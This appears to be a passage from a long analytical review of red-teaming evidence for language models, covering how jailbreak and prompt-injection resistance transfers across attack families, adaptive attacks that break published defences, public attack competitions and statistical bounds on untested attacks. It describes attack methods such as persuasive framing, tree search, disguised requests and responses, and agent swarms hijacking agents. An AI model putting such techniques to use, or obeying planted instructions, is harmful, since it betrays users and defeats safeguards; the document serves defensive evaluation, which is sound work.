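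Part of Fable 5's advantage came from not answering. It returned some text in 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among answered attempts, tree search succeeded at similar rates, with 10.1% on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. Success rates under persuasion still differed, at 3.1% on Opus 4.8, 0.7% on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that the models differ mainly in their resistance to persuasive framing and much less in resistance to search.

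That conclusion is plausible, but each model chose which messages to answer, so the three rates describe different sets of messages and are harder to compare. Fable 5 may have declined exactly the messages that would have broken it. An attacker who gets no answer has also failed, so a developer who cares about harm would also want the rates across all messages, answered or not.

A more serious complication for the jump in the persuasion rate is that Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models, with a newer attacking model that may have written better messages. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success in all families about equally, but that only persuasion rose. In support, Franco describes the gap between the two Fable models under tree search, among answered attempts, as "exactly zero", although the paper's own results put the rates at 9.7% and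 12.1%. That gap is still small next to the one for persuasion. The assumption of an equal effect is more doubtful. A tree search can discard a badly written message and try another, while a one-shot attack depends entirely on its first message, so a better writer might help persuasion most. Franco considers the direction of the change defensible but its size uncertain. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show how much of the rise came from the attacker, but Franco has not done so.

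Fable 5.1 was not tested against iterative refinement or static obfuscation. The iterative refinement campaign covered 38 of the 55 subcategories on Opus 4.8 but only 27 on Fable 5, where a software fault stopped it. The refinement rates for those two models are therefore not strictly comparable.

The five judges also saw only what the fast scorer had flagged, so they could remove false successes but not recover missed ones. In the tree search on Fable 5.1, the attacking model did its own scoring, and the judges confirmed 93.8% of what it flagged. For Fable 5, which had a different scorer, they confirmed 59.9%. A scorer that flags only clear cases will tend to miss more of the doubtful ones, so the tree-search rate may be more understated for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5. If so, the success rates of persuasion and tree search on Fable 5.1 are less close than they appear.

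### Two causes of failure

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed the best-known explanation of why safety training fails. They named two causes, and their explanation also suggests when resistance should carry over from one attack family to others.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (Wei et al., 2023) proposes two reasons why attacks succeed against safety-trained models. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions and be helpful, but also to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a message that sets these aims against each other, so that refusing would mean breaking off a role, format or task that the model has learned to carry through. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model gains a vast range of abilities from its general training, such as reading encoded text or rare languages, while its safety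 training covers a narrower range of inputs. A harmful request may get through if it is in a form that the model can read but has seldom practised refusing.

On this account, resistance to one attack should carry over to another when the same repair stops both. Teaching a model to refuse encoded requests might help with other encodings, but there is no reason it should help against persuasion, which is written in ordinary language and exploits a different weakness. A repair for competing objectives is hard to make permanent, because the developer can't remove the other objective. For example, developers have optimised commercial assistants to handle code and structured queries reliably, and Fang and colleagues suggest that this may make the assistants vulnerable to requests in the form of code.

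Static obfuscation had almost stopped working on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but attacks that reframe the request in ordinary language still succeeded. Franco describes the remaining weakness as one of context rather than wording, and concludes that obfuscation alone is no longer a viable attack on frontier models.

But the static templates included role-play, which works mainly through competing objectives, and the six templates together almost never succeeded. All six are fixed and well documented, so Anthropic could have trained its models on them, whichever weakness each one exploits. The near-zero success rates may therefore reflect training on these templates more than a general repair of either weakness.

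The results of Fang and colleagues support that reading. Disguised requests had an average success rate of 26.0% on GPT-5.1, and the two most successful attacks on that model were of this kind. The study tested different models from another developer and judged more leniently, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Still, its results make it hard to accept a general conclusion about obfuscation from six templates. New disguises can succeed even when training on the old ones seemed to have fixed the weakness.

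Neither study was designed to test the two causes. Such a test would, for each cause, train a model against one attack with that cause, then compare its resistance to new attacks with the same cause and new attacks with the other. Without that experiment, developers can use Wei and colleagues' account to judge which inferences are risky, but not to predict how far a particular repair will extend to other attacks.

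### Training on plain requests

The strongest result suggesting that resistance carries over between attack families comes from a defence that needs no examples of jailbreaks. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) leaves a language model's weights unchanged and adjusts some of its attention heads, the components through which one part of a text influences how the model processes another. The defence picks 20% of the heads and multiplies the output of each by a factor between one fifth and five, which depends on the text the model is reading at that point. Training determines which heads are picked and the rule for setting the factors. The adjustment applies only while the model reads the prompt.

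Obidov and colleagues tested the defence on five open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters, against nine kinds of harmful prompt. In the standard version, they trained it on 30 examples: 15 harmless prompts and 15 harmful ones, drawn equally from plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG, an automated search for strings that weaken refusals. The defended models rejected 96.58% of the harmful test prompts. When all 15 harmful examples were plain requests, the rate was 96.44%. It was 98.32% with only human-written jailbreaks as the harmful examples, and 97.18% with only GCG prompts.

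Without the defence, the models already rejected between 43% and 87% of the prompts, and 71% on average. The defence therefore reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from about 29% to under 4%, which is still impressive for 15 plain examples.

The version trained on plain requests was tested on eight attack families that its training left out, but six of them use the model's gradients to search for effective strings of tokens. A defence that stops one of these six might well stop the others for the same reason. The other two, human-written jailbreaks and PAIR, in which an attacking model repeatedly refines its message, work in a clearly different way. None of the nine kinds of test prompt used a cipher or a foreign language, although Obidov and colleagues mention both as known methods of attack. By Wei and colleagues' account, these would have been the most informative to include, because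 they test whether resistance extends to forms of input that the safety training did not cover.

The averages below are calculated from the results for the five models and show each group separately. All figures are percentages of attacks rejected, and the defence is the version trained on plain requests.

| Attack | No defence | Defended, attack fixed in advance | Defended, attack adapted to the defence |
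|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5 | 95.6 | 88.9 |
| Five other token searches | 75.0 | 97.0 | not run |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 57.2 | 94.4 | not run |
| PAIR | 48.9 | 93.8 | 81.5 |

The defence carried over to the two families that differ most from token search. Rejection of PAIR's prompts rose from about half to 94%, a gain that the similarity of the token searches can't explain. The benefit was less consistent on some models. On DeepSeek-7B, the defence rejected 84.7% of PAIR's prompts, its lowest result against attacks fixed in advance.

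The last column shows how often the attacks succeeded when they targeted the defended model directly. PAIR's success rate tripled, from about 6% to 18.5%, and GCG's rose from 4% to 11%. On DeepSeek-7B, adaptive GCG succeeded 28.5% of the time. Averaged over both attacks and all five models, the defence rejected 85.23% of attempts, more than the two rival defences tested in the same way (79.45% and 65.70%). Both adaptive attacks are general methods that don't exploit how this defence works. An attack designed specifically against the adjusted heads might do better.

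The way Obidov and colleagues trained the defence may explain the transfer. They paired the harmful examples with refusals in each model's own style, so the training strengthened a response that the model already had. If the model can still detect a harmful request inside a jailbreak, making that response easier to trigger should help against many attack families. It would do little against requests so well disguised that the model doesn't detect the harm until it has begun to answer. The test included no such requests, so that prediction remains untested here.

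A model can also resist every attack family by refusing everything. Models given ordinary fine-tuning on the same 30 examples rejected 96.14% of attacks, almost as many as with AttentionSwitch, but gave helpful answers to only 24.64% of harmless prompts. With AttentionSwitch trained on plain requests, the models still helped with 98.52%. They also wrongly refused 10.32% of a set of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, compared with 8.64% before. Any claim that a defence works across families therefore needs to include figures for how the model responds to harmless prompts.

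### Weaknesses that models share

Another argument that resistance carries over between attack families starts from attacks that work on more than one model. Angell, Brinkmann and He (*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, 2025) examined 20 open models from three developers, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. An attack's strength on a model was its average score over the ten answers, and it succeeded if at least one answer scored 0.5 or higher.

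They measured the similarity of two models using only harmless prompts. For each of 10,000 prompts, they found the 100 other prompts that each model represented most similarly, in a layer about four-fifths of the way through the network. They then calculated how much the two models' sets of 100 overlapped. The more similar two models were, the better an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Predictions were never poor between very similar models, but they were sometimes good between dissimilar models too.

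To test whether similarity between models helps jailbreaks transfer, Angell and colleagues made some models more alike. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in the imitator's own refusals to preserve its safeguards. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator became more likely to work on the model it imitated, even though the imitator's training data included none of that model's responses to harmful requests.

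Angell and colleagues infer that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text, and that the failure of safety training to generalise can't fully explain why jailbreaks work. The imitation experiment is good evidence that a model's ordinary behaviour carries information about its weaknesses, but it is weaker evidence against Wei and colleagues' explanation. Two models that represent text in the same way may, for that reason, have the same gaps in their safety training, so both explanations could be true.

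More importantly, these experiments test whether one attack transfers between models, not whether a model that resists one family resists another. If many families exploited the same flaw, repairing it would protect against all of them. The success of AttentionSwitch, which also works inside the model, is consistent with this. But in the matrix of Fang and colleagues, a model could resist one disguised attack completely and fail against another, which suggests that there is more than one flaw to repair.

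More practically, a company that depends on a model nobody has tested against some attack family could use the result to interpret tests of a similar model. An attack that worked well on the similar model would be a serious warning, but a failed attack would be much weaker reassurance. For example, one of the two Fable models is the direct successor of the other, and they presumably have much in common, yet their resistance to persuasion differed by a factor of 18. The changed attacker may account for some of that difference, and nobody has published a measure of how similar the two models are.

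### Judging the answer

Angell and colleagues think the flaw lies in the model itself, so they recommend safeguards outside it, including classifiers that check its answers. An output classifier has an advantage against untested families because it doesn't need to recognise the attack. A forbidden set of instructions is the same text whether the attacker got it by persuasion, by automated search or by a disguise that nobody has seen before, so a classifier that blocks it in one case should block it in the others.

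The leading example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for a model's inputs and outputs on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Human testers then spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would work on most of the forbidden questions. None found one that got answers as detailed as those of an unguarded model. The testers could choose any attack family and change their approach when it failed, so this is better evidence about untested attacks than a fixed list of prompts would be. But the definition of success was demanding, and a method that works on only one question can still do harm. In a later public challenge, one participant found a universal jailbreak.

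Some attacks change the answer as well as the request, contrary to what the argument for output classifiers assumes. For example, an attacker can ask for the answer in code or in a rare language. WordGame, one of the 30 attacks in the collection of Fang and colleagues, disguises both the request and the response. When Angell and colleagues scored jailbreaks of this type, their judge had to decode the answers too. A classifier that can't decode what the model can write has the same mismatch that Wei and colleagues found in safety training. It resists new ways of asking only when it can understand the answer.

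Even a readable answer can be hard to judge. Franco's five judges did much the same job as an output classifier, but after the answers had been given. Of the same 6,840 flagged answers, one judge rated 66.5% harmful, another 20.0%, and the other three between 58% and 66%. In a small sample of persuasion jailbreaks that all five had confirmed, about a fifth of the answers began with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing, and then supplied what the attacker wanted. Here too the attack had shaped the answer, this time through a prompt that included a respectable reason for writing it. A classifier that reads only the opening lines would have let many of these answers through.

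Prompt injection is even harder for this kind of safeguard. If planted instructions make an AI agent forward a document to a stranger, the message may contain nothing that any classifier would block. Sending it is harmful because the user never asked for it. To catch this, a safeguard has to identify what the user wanted and where each instruction came from, and good results at blocking forbidden text are weak evidence that it can.

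## What happens when attackers adapt to the defence that was tested?

Defenders must choose a defence before attackers choose how to attack it. Attackers can drop the methods that fail and keep one that works, so the average success rate over a set of attacks is a poor guide to what they will achieve. Fang and colleagues' 30 jailbreaks had an average success rate of 9.1% against GPT-OSS-120B, but the best reached 82%. Testing a 31st attack could raise that highest rate but not lower it. The highest success rate in a test is therefore only a lower bound on what attackers can achieve, however many other attacks failed.

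A fixed set of attacks also becomes less informative as developers work with it. They may train a model on those attacks, or adjust a filter until it catches them. Even comparing ten versions of a filter on the same attacks and keeping the best fits the filter to those attacks. *PIArena* (2026), which describes a platform for testing defences against prompt injection, reports that defences effective on one benchmark often failed on others. It also reports that adaptive attacks did much better than static ones against nearly every defence.

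### From 11% to 81%

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, measured how much more successful attacks can become when attackers adapt them. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes an experiment on an agent powered by the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known prompt injections much better than the previous version. The experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates four environments in which an agent might work: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack, and a bank.

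Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed new attacks for this particular model, using a random selection of the workspace tasks. They tested the attacks on other tasks they had set aside. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time.

The red team had set those tasks aside, so it can't have reached 81% by tailoring its attacks to them. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three environments, which the red team hadn't used to develop them. The model's resistance to the old attacks did not carry over to the new ones.

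Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so the 81% does not predict results for current models. The experiment is still useful because it compares old and new attacks on the same model. CAISI also found that repeating attacks without adapting them raised the average success rate across five harmful tasks from 57% to 80% when each attack was tried 25 times.

### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison for 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. For each defence, the researchers picked whichever of their methods seemed most likely to break it. One method follows the model's gradient. Another trains an attacking model by rewarding it for successful attempts. In the third, a language model repeatedly proposes variations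 on the most promising attacks so far. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on existing attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
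| | StruQ | every case tried |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know | Data Sentinel | above 80% |
| | MELON | 95% |

(For Data Sentinel, the figure is the model's accuracy on the task that the attacker substituted for the user's.)

Defences trained on existing attacks give the most direct evidence on whether resistance transfers, because their developers hoped that a model trained on varied attacks would learn to resist new ones. MetaSecAlign, one of these defences, had an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks, but 96% when Nasr and colleagues searched for attacks against it in the same setting. They compare this with image classifiers, where training on attacks computed in advance also failed against adaptive attackers. Adversarial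 training, which generates new attacks as the model learns, did better, at least against the kind of attack used in training.

Keeping a defence's design secret also helped, but far too little to rely on. The defence MELON runs the agent a second time with a different instruction and looks for actions that appear in both runs. The attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about this design, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew all of it.

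A defence that survives an automated adaptive attack may still fail against people. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated attack succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

The rates in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested them on different benchmarks and with different attacks. They also gave the attacker advantages that a real one might lack, such as access to a filter's confidence score after each attempt. They wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken at all, and deliberately did not try to establish how much effort it would take.

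### A public competition

A later competition, run by Gray Swan with several developers and the US and UK institutes, covered commercial models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. Participants tried prompt injections on agents that were using tools, writing code or operating a computer. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it.

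Participants succeeded 8,648 times and broke every model at least once. Their success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results look worse when counted by scenario. Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in all 37. A company that uses Opus 4.5 for one product cannot tell from the 0.5% rate whether that product resembles the 13 scenarios or the other 24.

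Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), a post for Gray Swan, concludes that more effort always produced more successes. Gray Swan sells security testing, but the published curves support this conclusion. But they don't show that participants kept finding new weaknesses. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant could add to the total each time by reusing a working attack with small changes.

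After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues re-ran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5 and succeeded 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes the same asymmetry. The exact percentages are less certain than the asymmetry, since 44 attacks is a small sample and participants could adapt what worked on one model for use on another.

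Because of this asymmetry, a model's resistance to attacks collected from weaker models is weak evidence that it resists other attacks. The attacks released from the competition are an extreme case. To avoid helping real attackers, the organisers published only 95, all of which had broken Qwen3 VL and failed on every closed model. Anyone who ran the public set against one of those closed models would therefore have seen almost no attacks succeed.

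Dziemian and colleagues call their attack success rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to single-turn attacks. Participants did have more information than most real attackers, including the earlier conversation and the exact action they had to cause. But an upper bound also requires that nobody could attack better than the participants, and successes were still coming at the same rate when the competition ended.

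### Newer models and stronger attackers

Newer models resist the competition's attacks almost completely. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack in its copy of the competition's data, after a manual check corrected one misjudged case. By then these attacks were no longer being revised, so the more informative results come from GPT-Red itself, an attacking model that can query its target and revise its attacks. OpenAI trained it against defending models that were learning at the same time, then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked the finished model in the competition's scenarios, it succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts.

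OpenAI also kept some material out of GPT-5.6's training: the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, one dataset from each area of use, and the whole area of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these tests. Robustness carried over to attacks and settings that the model hadn't trained on, but not fully. (Errors in the scoring may account for some of the shortfall.)

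The under-4% figure is weaker evidence about other attackers because GPT-Red both wrote the training attacks and ran the test. Schneier on Security reproduced figures that suggest a smaller gain. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. These results come from Anthropic, a competitor, and use a different counting rule, so they don't contradict OpenAI's. Still, we would expect this sort of difference if training against one attacker gave only partial protection against others.

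The strongest recent evidence that adaptive attacks still work comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 agents work together on each attack, in eight teams of two. The agents could share notes, see one another's best attempts and query the target up to 320 times in total. The table shows how many of the 100 scenarios ended with the target having resisted every attempt.

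| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70 | 31 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

In Google's tests, adaptive attackers built on its Flash models never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries, but a stronger attacker with more queries succeeded in about a third of the scenarios. A claim that a system withstood "adaptive" attacks therefore means little without a description of the attacker. Attackers also did better when they could learn from earlier attempts. Letting the Argon agents build up a record of what had worked in earlier scenarios cut the number of scenarios in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted them for 150 queries to 5.

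Two features of the study limit how far its results apply to real products. The attackers' goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, such as recording someone's blood pressure when the user had asked to book a tutor. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to measure whether a model ignores planted instructions, separately from whether it recognises harm. A model might resist more often when the action is plainly malicious. Google also switched off the safeguards outside its Gemini models for these tests. In a smaller test against Gemini 3.6 Flash with those safeguards on, a version of the swarm succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries, while a publicly available adaptive attack succeeded in 2.

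Some safeguards outside the model have held up against adaptive attackers. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups meant to stop a model from revealing secrets, using an attacker that evolved its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used ordinary code to check each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. However, a known secret is unusually easy for a program to look for, and most harmful answers can't be described so exactly.

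### How large a budget should the attacker have?

Nasr and colleagues take their standard from computer security, where researchers assume that the attacker knows the system's design and has ample computing power. By this standard, a defence that a cluster of processors can beat in 24 hours isn't secure. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) takes the opposing view that attackers without constraints are more useful for sanity checks than as realistic threat models, because they can typically get past any defence.

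A company that runs a model on its own servers can charge for queries, limit their number, ban accounts and restrict access. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* argues that layers of defence push attackers towards methods that take more resources or are easier to detect. If so, a test should report the resources an attack takes as well as whether it succeeds. Some safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) depend on estimates of attacker effort.

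This reply has some merit. Davies (2025), a researcher at UK AISI, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, although every system tested still failed in the end. Seven hours of expert work would put off many casual attackers. Limiting queries could also help. In the results of Kurakin and colleagues, stopping the strongest attacker at 150 queries would have held its successes against Gemini 4 Argon to 13 scenarios instead of 34, but would have made no difference for GLM-5.3. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) similarly found that limiting jailbreak attempts protected stronger models much more than weaker ones.

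To rely on this reply, a company needs to know how success rises with the attacker's budget. An ordinary attack success rate doesn't show this. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that it counts a success the same whether the attack took one query or the whole budget. *Fair ASR* (2026) adds that many published comparisons give attackers different budgets, as Fang and colleagues' study did.

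In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques on each of several models. They looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which they define as those that work on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five dangerous domains. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

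Those prices are for an attacker who picks techniques at random. Of the random combinations, 6.3% were universal on Grok 4.5 and 1.8% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When an experienced red teamer chose 500 combinations, 77% and 46% were universal, so a skilled attacker would need far fewer attempts. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target because of their cost, though they noted that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Their results therefore don't show how much an adaptive attacker would have to spend to break Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether any price is high enough to deter an attacker depends on the attacker's goal, and *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) suggests that future tests should weigh the cost of an attack against the value of its outcome.

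The company also needs evidence that its limits work on people who are trying to evade them. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) acknowledges that a determined attacker could get round account-level defences by switching accounts, and suggests identity checks like those in banking. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), which discusses attempts to copy a model by querying it, cites OpenAI's allegation that the Chinese developer DeepSeek sent queries through third parties to avoid detection. However, UK AISI reports that an automated attack that beat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers triggered many warnings during its development, so monitoring queries in batches might have caught it. The most convincing evidence would come from a red team that faced the company's real enforcement, could open new accounts after a ban, and recorded how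 far it got and what resources it used.

Bans are less useful against prompt injection than against jailbreaks, because the account that reads the planted instructions belongs to the victim. The attacker needs an account only to practise, and may be able to practise elsewhere. The attacks that broke Opus 4.5 worked on other models about half the time or more, so an attacker could develop an attack on one company's model and use it on another's. Wallace and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red developed its attacks in a simulation and then used them on the real system, where it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order. Limits on queries to the real agent wouldn't have restricted the practice in simulation.

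## How much should a clean result change the estimate for an untested family?

An attacker who can practise elsewhere can also choose an attack family that the developer never tested. If a model has resisted every attack from four families, the developer should be somewhat more confident that it will resist a fifth. There are ways to calculate how much more confident, but each depends on an assumption that red teaming tends to break. Most of these methods come from fields such as medicine, ecology and aircraft safety, where nobody chooses the next case in order to cause a failure.

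### More attempts within one family

If every attack in a family has the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that n attacks all fail is (1 − p)^n. That chance is about 5% when p = 3/n and smaller when p is larger, so statisticians treat 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the success rate after n failed attempts. No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which gives a bound of 2.3% for scenarios of that kind. For the injection that failed in all 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment, the bound is 1.5%.

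After a clean result, doubling the number of attempts halves the upper bound on the success rate, but only for attacks like the ones tested. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports that static templates succeeded in 17 of 46,956 attempts on Fable 5, or 0.04%. If those attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the templates' success rate would be about 0.05%. Tree search succeeded in 393 of 7,826 attempts, or 5.02%, which is about 139 times the static rate. Ten times as many static attempts would have given a more precise figure near 0.04%, but would not have shown that tree search succeeds about 5% of the time.

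The factor of 139 exaggerates the difference because attempts are counted differently for the two families. Static attacks succeeded 17 times, on at most 17 of the 7,826 requests, so tree search succeeded on at least 23 times as many requests.

The 3/n bound also requires the red team to draw its attempts from the family independently and at random, which red teams rarely do. The 46,956 static attempts were six templates applied to the same 7,826 requests. Even if all 17 successes came from one template, it worked on only 0.2% of requests, so all six were practically useless against Fable 5. But anyone who wants to know whether a seventh template would work has a sample of six, not 46,956. Six failures out of six give an upper bound of 39% on the share of templates that work, and that's if the six were a random selection. (The 3/n shortcut is too crude for such a small n, so this figure comes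 from the exact formula.)

### More families

To estimate anything about an untested family, we have to treat the families themselves as the sample. We say that a system passes a family if the attack success rate stays below some threshold, such as 1%, and that the family breaks the system otherwise. We assume that the families are exchangeable, which means that before testing we have no reason to expect any of them to be more dangerous than the others. We also assume that we know nothing about the share of families that break the system, so we use a uniform prior, which gives every share from 0% to 100% the same probability.

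After k passes and no breaks, the probability that the next family breaks the system is 1/(k + 2). With four passes that is 1/6, or 17%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) applied the same rule to software development methods in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A method that has succeeded in all n uses will succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), so a short record of success leaves a substantial chance of failure.

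The risk grows when several untested families remain. After four passes, the system passes the next family with probability 5/6. If it does, it has five passes, and the probability for the one after that is 6/7. The chance of passing five more in a row is therefore

5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 × 8/9 × 9/10 = 5/10,

which leaves a 50% chance that at least one of the five breaks the system. In general, the chance that at least one of m further families does so is m/(k + m + 1).

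| Families passed | Chance that the next one breaks the system | Chance that at least one of the next five does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 83% |
| 4 | 17% | 50% |
| 10 | 8% | 31% |
| 30 | 3% | 14% |
| 94 | 1% | 5% |

The middle column applies to an attacker who picks one untested family at random. The last column applies to an attacker who can try all five and keep whichever works, which is usually more realistic. Reducing the risk in the last column to 5% would take clean results on 94 families, about three times the number of single attacks that Fang and colleagues ran.

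With a fixed number of attempts, testing more families leaves fewer attempts for each. A red team with 1,200 attempts could run 300 on each of four families. If none succeeded, the upper bound on each family's success rate would be 1%, and the chance that the next family breaks the system would be 17%. If the team instead ran 100 on each of 12 families, again without success, the bound for each would rise to 3%, but the chance for the next family would fall to 7%. A company that worries mainly about unfamiliar attacks should prefer the second plan if it can tolerate a 3% success rate.

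Fang and colleagues' results on GPT-OSS-120B allow a rough check of the formulas, using single attacks in place of families. Suppose a red team tries five of the 30 attacks and misses Mousetrap and RTS-Attack, which each worked on more than half of the requests. If only those two count as breaks, the formulas give a 14% chance that the next attack breaks the model and an 81% chance that at least one of the remaining 25 does. The actual chances are 8% for a randomly chosen next attack and 100% for an attacker who tries all 25. The estimates are reasonably close, but a check on one model is weak evidence that the formulas work.

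Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. Red teams usually start with well-known families, and developers train their models on the same ones. In that case, the untested families are more dangerous on average than the tested ones, and 1/(k + 2) is too low. A red team that starts with adaptive search and leaves old ciphers until last has probably tested the most dangerous families first, which would make the estimate too high.

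The uniform prior can also be challenged, because it implies that half of all families will break the system, on average. A developer with a good record might instead expect one in ten to do so, and hold that view as firmly as if it came from ten earlier tests. Four passes would then lower the estimate for the next family from 10% to 7%, and ten passes to 5%. These figures are better than those in the table, but most of the confidence comes from the developer's starting belief rather than the tests.

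A uniform prior also makes it certain that some family will eventually break the system if the supply of families never runs out. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) distinguish a low failure rate from perfection, the complete absence of faults. If we start with a 10% belief that no family can break the system and spread the other 90% evenly over the possible failure rates, ten passes raise that belief to 55%. If we start at 1%, they raise it to only 10%. The lower starting point seems more reasonable for language models, since participants in Gray Swan's competition broke all 13 models they attacked.

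### Families that pass for the same reason

Several passes may provide much less evidence than the same number of independent results. Suppose a filter stops six kinds of automated search because all of them produce meaningless strings. The red team can record six passes, but it has learned only that the filter stops meaningless strings. The six token searches in the test of AttentionSwitch may be an example.

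A formula for averages gives a sense of the loss. If k results each have correlation ρ with every other, their average is as uncertain as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent results. With ρ = 0.5, ten families count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Twenty count as 1.9, and no number of families can count as more than two. Putting 1.8 in place of ten in the earlier formulas raises the risk from the next family from 8% to 26%, and the risk from the next five from 31% to 64%. This substitution is only rough, because the formula describes averages and not predictions about the next case.

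Correlation between the tested families doesn't always make passes less informative. If the untested family is another automated search that produces meaningless strings, the six passes are good evidence that the filter will stop it. They are poor evidence that the filter will stop persuasion, which it would have to detect by something other than meaningless text. The correction above applies when the tested families share a feature that the untested one lacks.

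A red team can't estimate ρ from a system that passed everything, since such a record fits any value of ρ. It would need results for the same families on many systems, to see which ones tend to succeed together. (Safeguards can share weaknesses too, which engineers treat as common-cause failure.)

Engineers face a similar problem when they test safety software. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined a protection system for a nuclear power plant. They found that assuming independent tests can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with an unacceptably high failure rate may still be very likely to pass long testing without failing. They derived more cautious bounds that account for an assessor's doubts about independence.

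Software may pass every test because all the inputs were easy for it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that more passes may not rule this out, so the assessor needs some other kind of evidence. A few failures during testing can help. In red teaming, likewise, a few successes at least show that the attacks were capable of working, while a clean record may only show that they were weak.

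### Estimating what nobody has seen

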